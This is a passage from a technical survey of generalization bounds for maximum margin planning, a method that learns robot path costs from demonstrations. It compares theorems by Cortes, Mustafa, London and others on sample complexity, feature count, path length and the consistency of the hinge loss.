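The condition on the largest loss is hard to meet on a map when the loss is the number of wrong cells, because few random paths have the maximum number. It is easy to meet if every wrong path has the same loss. Capping the loss at a moderate number of wrong cells would be a compromise (own suggestion).

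Sampling adds three terms to the bound. One contains the logarithm of the number of outputs, which for paths is up to H ln 8, so the bound again depends on the square root of path length. Another is proportional to 32‖w‖² and is the largest in practice. With weights of norm 2.6 and 44 features, the fewest the theorem allows, it takes about six billion demonstrations to bring this term below 1 (own arithmetic).

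The theorem therefore cannot explain good results with small samples, but Honorio and Jaakkola observed such results on synthetic data. They trained on 100 examples and repeated each experiment 30 times. For choosing 4 items out of 15, training with random outputs gave a test loss of 30%, compared with 45% for the full maximum, and took about a quarter of the time. For spanning trees, the test losses were 56% and 61% respectively.

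The training loss in these experiments is a product, like the penalty in slack rescaling. If a planner cannot search for the worst path under such a penalty, sampling paths instead might help.

### A random sign for every step and cell

Cortes and colleagues work with noise-free predictors and allow any bounded loss that is zero only for the correct output. They assume the score is a sum over factors, each depending on a small part of the output. For a path, we can use one factor per step, whose score is minus the cost of the cell the robot enters. There are then H factors, each with k choices, where k is the number of cells on the map.

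They define two margin losses for a training example. In our notation, before any capping, these are

additive: maxₚ [Lᵢ(p) − w·ΔF(p)/m]

multiplicative: maxₚ Lᵢ(p)·[1 − w·ΔF(p)/m].

The additive and multiplicative losses are both set to 0 if negative and to M, the largest possible path loss, if greater than M. With m = 1, the additive loss is the structured hinge loss capped at M, and the multiplicative loss is the capped penalty of slack rescaling. The training hinge loss of maximum margin planning can therefore appear directly in the bound, without the doubling that the 2003 theorem required.

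For weights of norm at most B and the additive loss, their theorems give, with probability at least 1 − δ (own substitution of the path factors),

expected path loss ≤ average training margin loss + 4√2·(BR/m)·H√(k/n) + M√(ln(1/δ)/2n).

The complexity term comes from what Cortes and colleagues call factor graph Rademacher complexity. Ordinary Rademacher complexity assigns one random sign to each planning problem. The factor graph version assigns a separate sign to every combination of problem, step and cell, and measures how well the cell costs can match those signs. It is easy to estimate because the costs are linear in w.

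A contraction lemma connects the two versions. Suppose a loss depends on a list of numbers and changes by at most μ times the Euclidean length of any change in that list. The lemma lets us replace the one sign on the loss with separate signs on the numbers if we also multiply by √2·μ. Here the list contains the cost of every cell at every step. A path uses H of these numbers, so μ is √H/m. The square root of k appears because the signs apply to every cell, including those no sensible path would visit.

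Path planning allows a better use of the same lemma (own derivation). A cell costs the same at whichever step the robot enters it, so a list of k cell costs is enough, instead of kH numbers. If no path visits a cell twice, μ is still √H/m, and the complexity term becomes

2·(BR/m)·(√(2Hk) + H)/√n.

With H = 100 and k = 10,000, the new term is about 19 times smaller than the original. Either term alone makes the bound vacuous until it falls below H. If BR/m is 1, this takes about 920 demonstrations for the new term, compared with 320,000 for the original.

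The original theorem has the advantage that H and k may differ between training problems. If 90 maps allow paths of up to 20 steps, 10 maps allow up to 200, and all maps are the same size, we can replace H with the root mean square of these limits over all 100 maps, which we calculate to be about 66. The version of the bound that uses the actual training maps has a slightly larger confidence term.

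For the multiplicative loss, the complexity term has an extra factor M, because the path loss multiplies the cost difference. If M grows in proportion to H, the term grows with H². But slack rescaling requires only a fixed margin, which smaller weights can sometimes meet. On the road and grass map with non-negative costs, the smallest weights have norm 0.25 for the fixed margin and 1 for the loss-scaled one. Since M is 5, the extra factor raises the fixed-margin figure to 1.25, compared with 1 for the loss-scaled margin (own arithmetic), so the additive bound is slightly better here. Its advantage is much larger when a near-copy of the demonstration requires larger weights under a fixed margin.

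Cortes and colleagues say a refined contraction lemma can remove the dependence on the number of choices, but their explicit bound for weights of limited Euclidean norm still depends on that number.

### From a square root to a logarithm

Suppose that the cost of every cell on a map of k cells changes by ε. The largest change in any cell's cost is ε, but the Euclidean length of the change is ε√k, which is 100ε for 10,000 cells. The hinge loss changes by at most 2Hε, so the Euclidean length overstates the effect on the loss. Mustafa and colleagues avoid the factor of √k by measuring the largest change instead.

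They do this with a covering argument. They list the feature vectors of all choices for all factors in every training map, which gives nkH vectors in total when the output is a path. A cover of the weights then only has to reproduce w·φ on this list to within a small error. If each step cost is off by at most ε, each path cost is off by at most Hε and the margin loss by at most 2Hε/m. The length of the list, and therefore k, enters the bound only through a logarithm, by the result of Zhang's that the 2003 theorem also builds on.

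The last step is Dudley's entropy integral, which combines covers of many different accuracies into a bound on the Rademacher complexity. For the path loss divided by H, the complexity term is (own substitution)

8/n + 288·(BR/m)·(ln n)·√(ln(2nkH(8nBR/m + 3) + 1))/√n.

The rate in k is much better than that of Cortes and colleagues, but the constant is much worse. With BR/m = 1, H = 100 and 1,000 demonstrations, the new term is smaller only on maps with more than about 4.5 million cells (own arithmetic). At that size, both terms are around 380, although the loss cannot exceed 1. The improvement is therefore only theoretical for a planner with a few thousand demonstrations.

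The 2003 theorem also grew only logarithmically with the number of choices, but it covered only the fraction of wrong labels. The bound of Mustafa and colleagues allows arbitrary bounded losses and factors that join several parts of the output. If each factor joins v parts with c values each, their bound grows only with √v, while that of Cortes and colleagues grows with c^(v/2).

Mustafa and colleagues do not settle whether the logarithm is necessary. The bound for averaged weights, derived from the regret argument, also holds with high probability and contains no k. So if the logarithm is necessary, the reason must be that the theorem covers every weight vector at once, not just the output of one algorithm (own observation).

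Mustafa and colleagues remove the logarithm when they bound the expected loss, averaged over training sets. Their proof replaces one training example with another and measures how far the regularised minimiser moves, much as Zhang leaves one out. The proof treats the capped margin loss as convex, which is incorrect, so it strictly applies only to the hinge loss without the cap. The result for the best λ is 4√2·κ‖w*‖/(m√n), where κ is the greatest length of a path's feature vector. The leave-one-out argument above gives half of this when m = 1, since A is at most 2κ. Mustafa and colleagues believed their bounds were the first that did not depend on the number of labels, but Zhang had published such bounds in 2004.

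### Repeated passes and several routes on one map

With that correction, Mustafa and colleagues also bound the expected loss of stochastic gradient descent, which at each step picks a training problem at random and updates the weights using that problem alone. The bound covers learners that reuse demonstrations, which the online-to-batch argument could not do. After about n² steps of size proportional to n^(−3/2)/κ, the expected loss of the averaged weights exceeds that of the best fixed weights by a term of order κ/√n. With 100 demonstrations, this takes on the order of 10,000 steps, or a hundred visits to each demonstration.

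The proof compares two runs of the learner whose training sets differ in one example. When both runs use the same example at a step, the convexity of the hinge loss limits how much further apart they can move. A step with the differing example can separate them more, but this happens only once every n steps on average. Small steps limit the total separation, and therefore the difference between training and test loss. But if the steps are too small, the learner makes little progress on the training maps. Taking n² steps balances these two effects.

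Another theorem in the same paper covers training data in independent groups, such as documents, each with J dependent examples. It assumes that dependence within a group fades with distance and that examples a places apart are nearly independent. The bound then resembles the one for independent examples, but with an effective number of examples of about nJ/(2a), where n is now the number of groups.

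In planning, a group could be a map on which someone has drawn several routes. If 50 maps have ten routes each, the effective number of examples is between 50 and 250 (own arithmetic). The lower figure is safer because all the routes on a map share its terrain, so there is no reason for the dependence between them to fade (own observation). Setting a to half the number of routes per map requires no fading, and each map then counts as one example. The theorem could help more with a long drive that a robot records in successive sections, because the terrain gradually changes.

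### Forbidding paths during or after training

A robot may have to avoid certain areas as well as follow a connected path. *Generalization Analysis on Learning with a Concurrent Verifier* (Nishino, Nakamura and Yasuda, 2022) studies a module that checks each output of a predictor and replaces those that break a rule. If the module is in place during training, existing bounds based on Rademacher complexity remain valid, including those for structured prediction. For a planner, this is because removing paths from the set over which the minimum is taken does not make the hinge loss more sensitive to the cell costs (own explanation).

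Adding the rule only after training is riskier. Nishino and colleagues analyse this for ordinary classification, where the loss is 1 for any wrong class. If the candidate predictors include a perfect one and the learned predictor is within ε of it, then after applying the rule the learned predictor is still within ε of the best corrected candidate. If no candidate is perfect, a predictor that was nearly the best without the rule may be far from the best with it, even when the rule never forbids a right answer.

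A similar case arises in planning when an operator adds a no-go area to a planner trained without it. If no weights reproduce all the demonstrations, the old weights may be a poor choice for the remaining paths, and retraining with the no-go area in place would be safer.

### How the bounds compare

The table shows how each bound's complexity term grows, with the path loss counted in cells and the feature bound R held fixed. It leaves out logarithms of 1/γ and confidence terms. We assume that A and M both grow in proportion to H. For the two bounds with noisy weights, γ is the cost advantage per unit of ‖ΔF(p)‖₁. For the multiplicative loss, γ is the fixed margin at weight norm 1. In every row, 1/γ equals ‖w‖/m, the weight norm divided by the margin before scaling.

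| Bound | Holds | n | 1/γ | H | Choices per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret bound, averaged weights | with high probability | √(ln n/n) | linear | H | none |
| 2003 theorem, one variable per step | with high probability | √(ln n/n) | linear | H√(ln H) | √(ln k) |
| Zhang, extended to path loss | on average | 1/√n | linear | H | none |
| The same, separable problems | on average | 1/n | squared | H² | none |
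| McAllester, restated by Honorio and Jaakkola | with high probability, noisy weights | √(ln n/n) | linear | H | none |
| Honorio and Jaakkola, random paths | with high probability, noisy weights | (ln n)^1.5/√n | squared | H^1.5 | √ln of the number of moves |
| Cortes and colleagues, additive | with high probability | 1/√n | linear | H | √k |
| Cortes and colleagues, multiplicative | with high probability | 1/√n | linear | H² | √k |
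| Mustafa and colleagues, all weights | with high probability | (ln n)^1.5/√n | linear | H√(ln H) | √(ln k) |
| Mustafa and colleagues, regularised minimiser | on average | 1/√n | linear | H | none |

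## How the number of features and the length of the path enter

Most of the bounds in the table above grow linearly with the path length H, and the table has no column for the number of features, d. But the table holds the feature bound R fixed, and R can grow when we describe each cell with more features. The table also counts the path loss in cells, so some of the growth with H only reflects that a longer path has more cells to get wrong. (Derivations, examples and arithmetic in this section are our own unless we name a source.)

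Features and path length enter mainly through one constant, A, the greatest length of the feature difference ΔF(p) between an allowed path and the demonstration. The regret derivation gave

Σₜ Lₜ(p̂ₜ) ≤ Σₜ hₜ(w*) + √2·A‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)).

After we divide by n, the last term is proportional to A/√n, apart from the logarithm. If A doubles and ‖w*‖ stays the same, we need about four times as many demonstrations for the same guarantee.

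### Irrelevant and redundant features

The derivation uses only dot products and Euclidean lengths, so the number of features, d, affects the bound only if it changes those. If each feature lies between 0 and 1, a cell's feature vector can be as long as √d. Each component of ΔF(p) then lies between −H and H, so A can reach H√d.

How fast R grows with the number of features depends on the kind of feature. If every cell belongs to exactly one of d terrain classes, R is 1 for any d. The first 2006 experiment used five colour classes of this kind. Smoothing them by local averaging gives the share of nearby cells in each class, and since the shares add up to 1, each set of smoothed copies adds at most 1 to R². Ratliff and colleagues' second experiment used means and standard deviations of quantities such as elevation, hue and laser reflection strength. Features like these are non-zero in most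 cells, so R² grows roughly in proportion to their number.

Redundant features do not loosen the Euclidean bound. Suppose grass is the only feature and we replace it with 100 identical copies. R rises from 1 to 10, but the learner can divide the old weight equally among the copies, which reduces ‖w*‖ to a tenth. The product A‖w*‖ stays the same.

If the 99 new features are irrelevant, ‖w*‖ does not fall. In the worst case, A rises tenfold and the same guarantee requires 100 times as many demonstrations. This happens only if the irrelevant features differ consistently between the two paths, as elevation might if one route follows a ridge. Random variation from cell to cell largely cancels along a path. For example, two routes of 100 cells might share no cells and differ in one relevant feature at every step. If 999 other features take independent random values between 0 and 1 in each cell,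 ΔF typically has a length of about 163, compared with a worst case of 3,162.

### Limiting the sum of the weights

When only a few features matter, we can get a better bound by measuring the weights by the sum of their absolute values, ‖w‖₁. We then measure the features by A∞, the largest absolute value of any component of ΔF(p). A cost difference is at most ‖w‖₁A∞. If the features are between 0 and 1, A∞ is at most H, regardless of the number of features.

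To benefit from this, the learner needs a different update, exponentiated gradient descent, which multiplies each weight by a factor instead of adding a correction. After problem t, it replaces the weight wⱼ with wⱼ·exp(−ηaⱼ), where η is the step size and aⱼ is the j-th component of the hinge loss's subgradient. It then rescales the weights so they add up to a fixed number B₁. One of them is a dummy weight with no feature attached, which lets the others add up to less than B₁. The weights stay positive, so with non-negative features no cell has a negative cost.

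The regret proof follows the earlier one but measures the distance to w* by relative entropy instead of squared Euclidean distance. If all weights start equal, this distance is at most ln(d + 1) at the start, and for non-negative w* with ‖w*‖₁ ≤ B₁ the regret on the hinge loss is at most

A∞B₁√(2n ln(d + 1)).

The comparable Euclidean bound, which uses a fixed step size and has no logarithm of n, is A‖w*‖√n. The next table compares the two bounds for 1,000 features between 0 and 1, with B₁ set to ‖w*‖₁. The weights have Euclidean norm 1 in every row, and the table gives the bounds as multiples of H√n.

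| Features of a cell | Weights in w* | Euclidean bound | Bound with ‖w‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| all may be non-zero | one non-zero | 31.6 | 3.7 |
| all may be non-zero | all of similar size | 31.6 | 118 |
| exactly one is 1, the rest are 0 | one non-zero | 1.4 | 3.7 |
| exactly one is 1, the rest are 0 | all of similar size | 1.4 | 118 |

The first row could describe a robot that only has to avoid water but receives 999 other measurements. In that case, the Euclidean bound requires about 72 times as many demonstrations as the other bound. The Euclidean bound is far better when there are a thousand terrain classes, each with its own cost. A designer who does not know how many features matter can run both learners and keep the one with the better guarantee, though this makes the confidence term slightly larger.

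In *Learning to Search*, Ratliff and colleagues cite robustness to many irrelevant features as the main benefit of exponentiated gradient descent, apart from keeping the weights positive. They connect it to regression with a penalty on ‖w‖₁, and argue that a few large values among many small ones suit robot planning, where costs can vary enormously. But their method exponentiates each cell's cost, not the weights, so the bound with ln(d + 1) does not apply to it.

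### Costs that are not linear in the features

A weighted sum of features is often too simple. The cost of crossing grass might be no higher than that of gravel on flat ground but much higher on a slope, where grass is slippery. A weighted sum of terrain and slope cannot express this, because it gives the same difference in cost between grass and gravel on every slope. Ratliff and colleagues noted in 2006 that kernels could make their formulation non-linear. A kernel computes dot products between very long feature vectors without writing the vectors out, and these vectors can include products such as grass times slope.

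The Euclidean bounds carry over to kernels unchanged, because the proofs use only dot products. R² becomes the largest value of the kernel between a cell and itself, which is 1 for the common Gaussian kernel. But kernels can be slow in practice, because the weights are a sum over the cells on all paths from earlier corrections. After 100 problems with 100-cell paths, computing the cost of one cell on a new map can take 20,000 kernel evaluations.

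*Boosting Structured Prediction for Imitation Learning* (Bagnell, Chestnutt and colleagues, 2006) introduced MMPBoost for outdoor robots and legged locomotion. MMPBoost instead constructs new features during training, using an ordinary classifier or regression method to find each one. LEARCH, from the later *Learning to Search*, is simpler. In each round it plans on the loss-adjusted maps, labels the cells on the planned paths +1 and those on the demonstrated paths −1, and fits a regression function to these labels. It then adds a small multiple of this function to the logarithm of the cost, so the cost rises where the planner wrongly went and falls where the demonstrator went.

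LEARCH can do much better than methods that learn linear cost functions. In one comparison by Ratliff and colleagues, the only features were smoothed copies of a grey-scale satellite image. The best linear cost function varied so little across the map that the planner returned the shortest route. LEARCH's exponentiated linear function matched the expert's behaviour well on a held-out region after six rounds.

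The regret theorem does not cover either method. It compares the learner with fixed weights on features that someone chose before seeing the demonstrations, whereas boosting chooses features to fit those demonstrations. LEARCH also has no squared-norm penalty and relies on early stopping, so it lacks the curvature that the proof uses.

Exponentiating the costs also makes the hinge loss non-convex in the weights. Suppose the demonstration is a single cell of cost 1, and the alternative is a single cell of cost eʷ with a path loss of 1. The hinge loss is then 2 − eʷ until w reaches ln 2, and this function is concave. The hinge loss is still convex in the cell costs, so if we ran LEARCH as an online learner, we could average the cost maps from all rounds and still convert observed losses into a bound on expected loss. But we would lack a theorem guaranteeing that the observed losses stay low.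 Ratliff and colleagues prove only that each exact step points in a direction that lowers the training objective, and they claim regret and generalisation bounds only for the linear case.

For exponentiated linear costs, we can adapt the crude covering argument from the first section. Let the cost of a cell be exp(w·φ(c)), with ‖w‖ at most B. A change of length s in w changes this cost by at most e^(BR)·Rs, so the cover must be finer by a factor of e^(BR). With probability at least 1 − δ,

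expected path loss ≤ average training hinge loss + 4ε + H√[(d ln(1 + 2BHR·e^(BR)/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n].

With 10 features, paths of up to 100 cells, 1,000 demonstrations, B = 5, R = ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the terms after the training loss add up to about 29 cells, compared with 23 for linear costs. That is a small increase for costs that can vary by a factor of 22,000, and it is small only because e^(BR) appears inside a logarithm. The bound contains d explicitly, whereas a bound based on the weight norm would typically avoid d but be multiplied directly by e^(BR), which is 148 here.

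For boosted costs without the exponential, each function that the regression method might return can serve as a feature. If there are N such functions with values between −1 and 1, the boosted cost is a linear cost with N features, and ‖w‖₁ is at most the sum of the step sizes, B₁. The Rademacher complexity of the path costs is then at most B₁H√(2 ln(2N)/n). For rules that compare one of 44 measurements with one of 100 thresholds, N is 4,400 and √(2 ln(2N)) is only 4.3.

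Early stopping can replace a penalty because it limits the sum of the step sizes. Ratliff and colleagues often use step sizes that shrink like 1/t or 1/√t. If the first step is 1, the first 100 steps add up to 5.2 for 1/t and 18.6 for 1/√t. A bound for boosting therefore has to control this sum and the richness of the regression functions. If the cost is the exponential of the learned function, the bound also has to limit the log-cost, since those 100 steps could otherwise multiply the cost by about 180 for 1/t and by over 100 million for 1/√t.

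LEARCH has also used small neural networks as regression functions, for which N is infinite. The factor graph complexity of Cortes and colleagues suits this case because it applies to general families of scoring functions. For a planner, it would measure how well the networks' cell costs can match random signs attached to the cells. One would still have to estimate this complexity for the networks used and multiply it by the slope of the exponential.

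### Path length and the factor 2HR

As noted earlier, A is at most 2HR. Substituting this limit into the regret bound gives

Σₜ Lₜ(p̂ₜ) ≤ Σₜ hₜ(w*) + 2√2·HR‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)).

The bound on the total path loss therefore has a factor H that the 2006 and 2007 theorems lack.

A simple map shows that the factor is necessary. The map has two routes of H cells each, one all road and the other all grass, and one feature per terrain. The demonstrator takes the road. Weights of 0 for road and 1 for grass satisfy the margin requirement exactly, because the grass route costs H more and has a path loss of H. For a single round, the printed bound is ‖w*‖, or 1 cell. But all costs are zero in that round, so the planner may choose the grass route and incur a loss of H cells.

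The factor disappears if we measure the loss per step. Dividing by nH gives

(1/n) Σₜ Lₜ(p̂ₜ)/H ≤ (1/n) Σₜ hₜ(w*)/H + 2√2·R‖w*‖√((1 + ln n)/n).

For separable demonstrations with R‖w*‖ = 1 and n = 1,000, the right-hand side is 0.25 for paths of any length. In this sense, Ratliff and colleagues were right to claim that the regret does not depend on the size of the policy. The path loss has to shrink along with the features, because if only the features were divided by H, the weights would have to grow by the same factor to keep the required cost differences.

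The same condition applies to the later claim that a finer grid does not affect generalisation. Halving the cell width roughly doubles the number of cells on a route, and so doubles its path features, cost and path loss. The same weights still satisfy the margin requirement, and the bound on the per-step loss does not change.

A finer grid can, however, introduce new alternatives with almost the same features as the demonstration. A road 4 metres wide is one cell across with 4-metre cells, but has four parallel lanes with 1-metre cells. If the demonstrator drove in one lane, a path in another lane has nearly the maximum path loss and nearly the same features. The margin then shrinks to almost nothing, even though the road is the same. A smoothed loss that ignores small sideways differences prevents this, but we have to specify the smoothing distance in metres, not in cells.

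### Cells that two paths share

A reaches 2HR only in the worst case, when the features on the two paths point in opposite directions. If all features are non-negative, as they often are, A is at most √2·HR. Shared cells cancel in ΔF(p), which reduces A further. If D(p) is the number of cells on exactly one of the two paths, the length of ΔF(p) is at most R·D(p).

On the road and grass map from earlier sections, with H = 8 and R = 1, the general limit on the length of ΔF is 16, and the limit for non-negative features is 11.3. The grass route and the demonstration have 13 unshared cells, and the actual length is 9.4. Using 9.4 instead of 16 reduces the number of demonstrations needed for a given bound by almost two thirds.

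The reduction can be much larger on a road network. Suppose all 200-cell routes to a mountain hut follow the same road except at one fork, where each branch is 20 cells long. Then A is at most 40R instead of 400R. But to measure how often the planner chooses the right branch, we should also divide the loss by 20 rather than 200, which removes the advantage over the general bound.

In round t, the regret proof uses only the path qₜ with the lowest cost minus loss, not the greatest difference over all allowed paths. We can therefore replace A²(1 + ln n) with the sum of ‖F(pₜ) − F(qₜ)‖²/t over all rounds. A path that winds across the whole map then affects the bound only if the loss-adjusted planner returns it. Rounds in which qₜ is the demonstrated path add nothing to the sum.

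These differences may still be larger than those for the paths the robot would drive. Ratliff and colleagues observed that the loss-adjusted path was generally worse than the final planned path on held-out terrain, because subtracting the loss makes the wrong areas more attractive.

### Dividing each example by its length

Dividing every loss by the same H makes errors on short demonstrations look small. The 2006 experiments instead divided each hinge loss by the length of its own demonstration, then squared it. Without the squaring, this changes the regret bound to

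Σₜ Lₜ(p̂ₜ)/|pₜ| ≤ Σₜ hₜ(w*)/|pₜ| + √2·(1 + κ)R‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)),

where |pₜ| is the number of cells on the demonstration, and κ is the greatest ratio between the length of an allowed path and that of the demonstration on the same map.

Path length now enters only through κ. If no allowed path is more than twice as long as the demonstration, 1 + κ is at most 3. A fixed limit of 200 cells for all paths works badly here, since a 10-cell demonstration makes κ equal to 20. Limiting each path to a multiple of the length of the shortest route from start to goal would work better, and the planner can also compute that length on a new map.

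The division changes which demonstrations influence the learner most when it cannot satisfy them all. For example, a 20-cell demonstration might have a hinge loss of 10 and a 200-cell demonstration a hinge loss of 20.

| Training objective | Short demonstration's share of the total | Long demonstration's share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain hinge loss | 33% | 67% |
| Divided by length | 83% | 17% |
| Divided by length, then squared | 96% | 4% |

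If some weights satisfy every margin requirement, they still do after the division, and the smallest such weights stay the same. The squared version needs an extra limit on the weights because its subgradient grows with the hinge loss. When κ, R and the largest allowed weight norm equal 1, its subgradient can have length 12, compared with 2 for the unsquared version.

In *Learning to Search*, which presents LEARCH, Ratliff and colleagues instead divide the features of the planned and demonstrated paths by each path's own length before subtracting one from the other. They introduced this for demonstrators who take longer routes than any cost function would justify. Suppose the demonstrator crosses 12 cells of uniform grass where 8 would do. The ordinary subgradient method keeps lowering the cost of grass, since that is the only way to reduce the 4-cell difference. With the normalised features,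 the difference is zero, so the cost of grass doesn't change.

This normalisation keeps every correction shorter than 2R, whatever the values of H and κ. But the normalised correction is no longer a subgradient of the hinge loss, so the regret proof does not apply. Ratliff and colleagues show only that it has a positive inner product with the original correction, unless the two paths' visit counts are proportional.

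### One long demonstration or many short ones

In all the bounds so far, a demonstration counts as one example however long it is. The per-step bound is the same for 100 demonstrations of 20 cells as for 100 demonstrations of 2,000 cells, although the longer ones show far more terrain.

London, Huang and Getoor (2016), in *Stability and Generalization in Structured Prediction*, prove bounds that can shrink with the size of each example as well as with the number of examples. They consider examples with l variables, such as the pixels of an image, where each variable consists of an input and a label. For a predictor drawn at random from a distribution Q, with probability at least 1 − δ,

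expected loss ≤ training loss + 2β‖Γ‖√{[KL + ln(2/δ)] / (2nl)}.

The paper writes m for our n and n for our l. The losses are averages over the l variables, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and a distribution fixed in advance. If β and ‖Γ‖ stay constant, doubling the size of each example improves the bound as much as doubling the number of examples.

The constant β measures stability, in that changing one variable may change the average loss by at most β/l. An earlier version of the theory, which London and colleagues published in 2013, required the predictions themselves to be stable. A route planner does not meet this condition, because a small change in one cell can switch the lowest-cost path to the other side of the map.

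The 2016 paper requires only that the loss be stable, and applies this to the ramp loss. In planning, the ramp loss is the lowest cost of any path minus the lowest value, over all paths, of a path's cost minus its loss. It lies between the path loss and the hinge loss. Changing one cell's features alters the cost of any path by at most 2R‖w‖, so it alters the ramp loss by at most 4R‖w‖, even if the planned path changes completely. London and colleagues find the same constant for graph labelling when the edge scores do not depend on the inputs.

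The other condition is weak dependence within an example. Γ is a matrix with one row and one column per variable. The entry in row i and column j measures how much the value of variable i can change the probabilities of variables j to l, given the variables before i. Each entry is between 0 and 1, and ‖Γ‖ is the largest row sum. ‖Γ‖ is 1 if the variables are independent. It is l if the first variable determines all the others, and the bound then grows with the size of the examples.

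For variables in a chain, London and colleagues show that ‖Γ‖ stays below 1 + 1.645ε if the influence of one variable on others k places away is at most ε/k². If the influence falls only as ε/k, ‖Γ‖ grows with the logarithm of the chain's length, which still allows the bound to shrink. For general graphs, they assume that influence falls faster. On a grid where each cell has four neighbours, the influence must be at most 1/(4 + ε)ᵏ at distance k, which gives ‖Γ‖ ≤ 1 + 4/ε. Natural terrain would rarely satisfy this, since a grass cell usually has grass next to it.

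Sharing weights is also essential. If every variable had its own weight, a larger example would add more weights to learn, and the gain would disappear. Maximum margin planning meets this condition because all cells share the same d weights. The paper's bounds for max-margin training do depend on d, roughly as √(d/(nl)). London and colleagues believe this dependence is unavoidable when using their kind of argument to convert a bound for random predictors into one for a fixed predictor.

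The simplest max-margin bound applies when the weights and input features have norm at most 1. For a single labelled image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels, with 10 weights, four neighbours per pixel, ‖Γ‖ = 1 and δ = 0.05, it limits the gap between expected and training loss to 0.23. For an image of 100 × 100 pixels, the bound is 1.96, which is vacuous. One example can therefore be enough, but it has to be very large even under ideal conditions.

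A demonstrated path does not satisfy the dependence condition if we use one variable per cell to indicate whether the path visits it. Suppose a route can pass a lake on the north or the south side. Knowing that the demonstrator went north fixes the labels of all the cells around the lake. Around a larger lake, more labels depend on this choice, so ‖Γ‖ grows with the size of the example.

We can avoid some of this dependence by cutting a long demonstration into sections and having the planner plan each one separately, given its start and end. If the loss of each section is between 0 and 1, then β is 1 and London and colleagues' bound applies with l equal to the number of sections. If the whole path satisfies the margin requirement, so does each section, as long as the alternatives do not use demonstrated cells from other sections.

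Suppose one section's influence on another k places away is at most 1/k², which allows neighbouring sections to be completely dependent. Then ‖Γ‖ is at most 2.65, and a demonstration with 50 sections counts for about as much as 7 independent sections. If a demonstration has fewer than 7 sections, the bound is better when we count the whole demonstration as a single example.

Some influences, such as the weather, last for the whole drive. If half of the drives take place in snow, the first section of a drive reveals the weather for the rest of it. ‖Γ‖ then equals the number of sections, and cutting the drive into sections makes the bound worse. Twenty short drives on different days would provide evidence about both kinds of weather, while one long drive provides evidence about only one.

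The guarantee also applies only to planning between the given ends of each section. It can show that the planner has learned to prefer gravel to mud, but it does not cover the choice between the two sides of the lake, because that choice has already been made when a section starts halfway along the north shore.

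## When no cost function separates the demonstrations

In most of the examples so far, some weight vector met every margin requirement, so the hinge loss in the bounds could fall to zero. Real demonstrators are less tidy. One person drives round a meadow and another drives straight across it, or someone avoids wet ground when no feature records moisture. The bounds still hold in such cases, but they limit the expected path loss by the smallest expected hinge loss that any weights can achieve, plus terms that shrink as demonstrations accumulate. The smallest hinge loss can be far above the smallest path loss, and more data does not close the gap. (Derivations, examples and arithmetic in this section are our own unless we name a source.)

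### Two routes and a divided demonstrator

Suppose a map has two routes, one over five gravel cells and the other over five grass cells. They share only the start and the goal, so whichever route the demonstrator takes, the other has a path loss of 5. Demonstrators choose gravel 60% of the time and grass 40%. The map doesn't show who is demonstrating, so the planner does best by always taking the gravel, which gives an expected path loss of 0.4 × 5 = 2.

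Let x be the amount by which the grass route costs more than the gravel route. The hinge loss is max(0, 5 − x) for a gravel demonstration and max(0, 5 + x) for a grass one. For x between −5 and 5, the expected hinge loss is

0.6(5 − x) + 0.4(5 + x) = 5 − 0.2x.

This falls to 4 at x = 5. Beyond that point the gravel demonstrations have zero hinge loss, while the hinge loss of the grass demonstrations keeps growing, so 4 is the minimum.

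The learner gets this case right, since x = 5 sends the planner over the gravel, but the guarantee is poor. With costs of 0 per gravel cell and 1 per grass cell, Zhang's leave-one-out argument gives a bound of 4 + 10/√n. The bound is 5 for 100 demonstrations, which is the largest possible loss, and 4.1 for 10,000. It never falls below 4, although the true expected loss is 2. This gap arises because each grass demonstration has a hinge loss of 10, of which 5 is for the wrong cells and 5 is for the cost advantage that the gravel demonstrations required.

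### Three routes

If there is also a third separate route, over five sand cells, and demonstrators choose gravel 40% of the time, grass 30% and sand 30%, then always taking the gravel gives an expected path loss of 0.6 × 5 = 3. Always taking either of the other routes gives 0.7 × 5 = 3.5.

Let a, b and c be the costs of the gravel, grass and sand routes. For a gravel demonstration, the hinge loss is the largest of 0, 5 + a − b and 5 + a − c. If all three routes cost the same, every demonstration has a hinge loss of 5. No other costs can do better, because a maximum is never below a weighted average of its members:

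h(gravel) ≥ 5 + a − b/2 − c/2

h(grass) ≥ 5 + b − 2a/3 − c/3

h(sand) ≥ 5 + c − 2a/3 − b/3.

When we multiply these lines by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and add them, the costs cancel and leave 5. The total can equal 5 only if the averaged terms in each line are equal, which requires b = c and a = c. The expected hinge loss is therefore smallest exactly when all routes cost the same.

If we start from equal costs and lower the gravel route's cost by 1, the hinge loss falls by 1 for the 40% of demonstrations that take that route and rises by 1 for the other 60%. The total loss therefore rises, even though gravel is the most popular route, because the other routes together have more demonstrations.

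Zero weights also make all routes cost the same, and they have no norm penalty, so the learner returns zero. With a lower limit of 0.1 on cell costs, it returns 0.1 for all three terrains. This happens for samples of any size in which each route has less than half of the demonstrations. A better tie-breaking rule would not help, because the learned costs would be the same if sand were the 40% route.

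### Features that miss something

Poor features can do more damage than disagreement, even when the demonstrator is perfectly predictable. Suppose every map has two separate five-cell routes whose recorded features differ only in slope. On 90% of maps, the demonstrator takes the flatter route, whose slopes add up to 0.2 less. On the other 10%, the flatter route crosses a bog that no feature records, so the demonstrator takes the steeper route, whose slopes add up to 4 more.

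Let s be the weight on slope. With any positive s the planner always takes the flatter route, and its expected path loss is 0.5. The expected hinge loss is

0.9·max(0, 5 − 0.2s) + 0.1·max(0, 5 + 4s),

which equals 5 + 0.22s for s between −1.25 and 25. It is smallest at s = −1.25, where it is 4.725. With that weight the planner seeks out steep ground, chooses wrongly on 90% of maps and has an expected path loss of 4.5. (A base cost of 2 per cell keeps all costs positive.) The bog maps prevail because their feature difference is twenty times as large, so a small change in s removes their entire hinge loss.

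Keshet, Maji and colleagues state in *Perturbation Models and PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bounds* that the error rate of the weights that minimise the hinge loss need not approach that of the best linear predictor, even with unlimited data and the same loss for every wrong output.

### When the hinge loss is consistent

A surrogate is a loss that we minimise in place of the one we care about. It is consistent if minimising it on unlimited data also minimises the true loss. The usual definition lets the scores be any function of the input, so for a planner we could set the path costs on each map freely. *Structured Prediction with Abstention via the Lovász Hinge* (2025) explains that we can then ignore the features and check each possible distribution of outputs separately. The three-route example is a failure of consistency under this definition, but the bog example is not, because it depends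 on having too few features.

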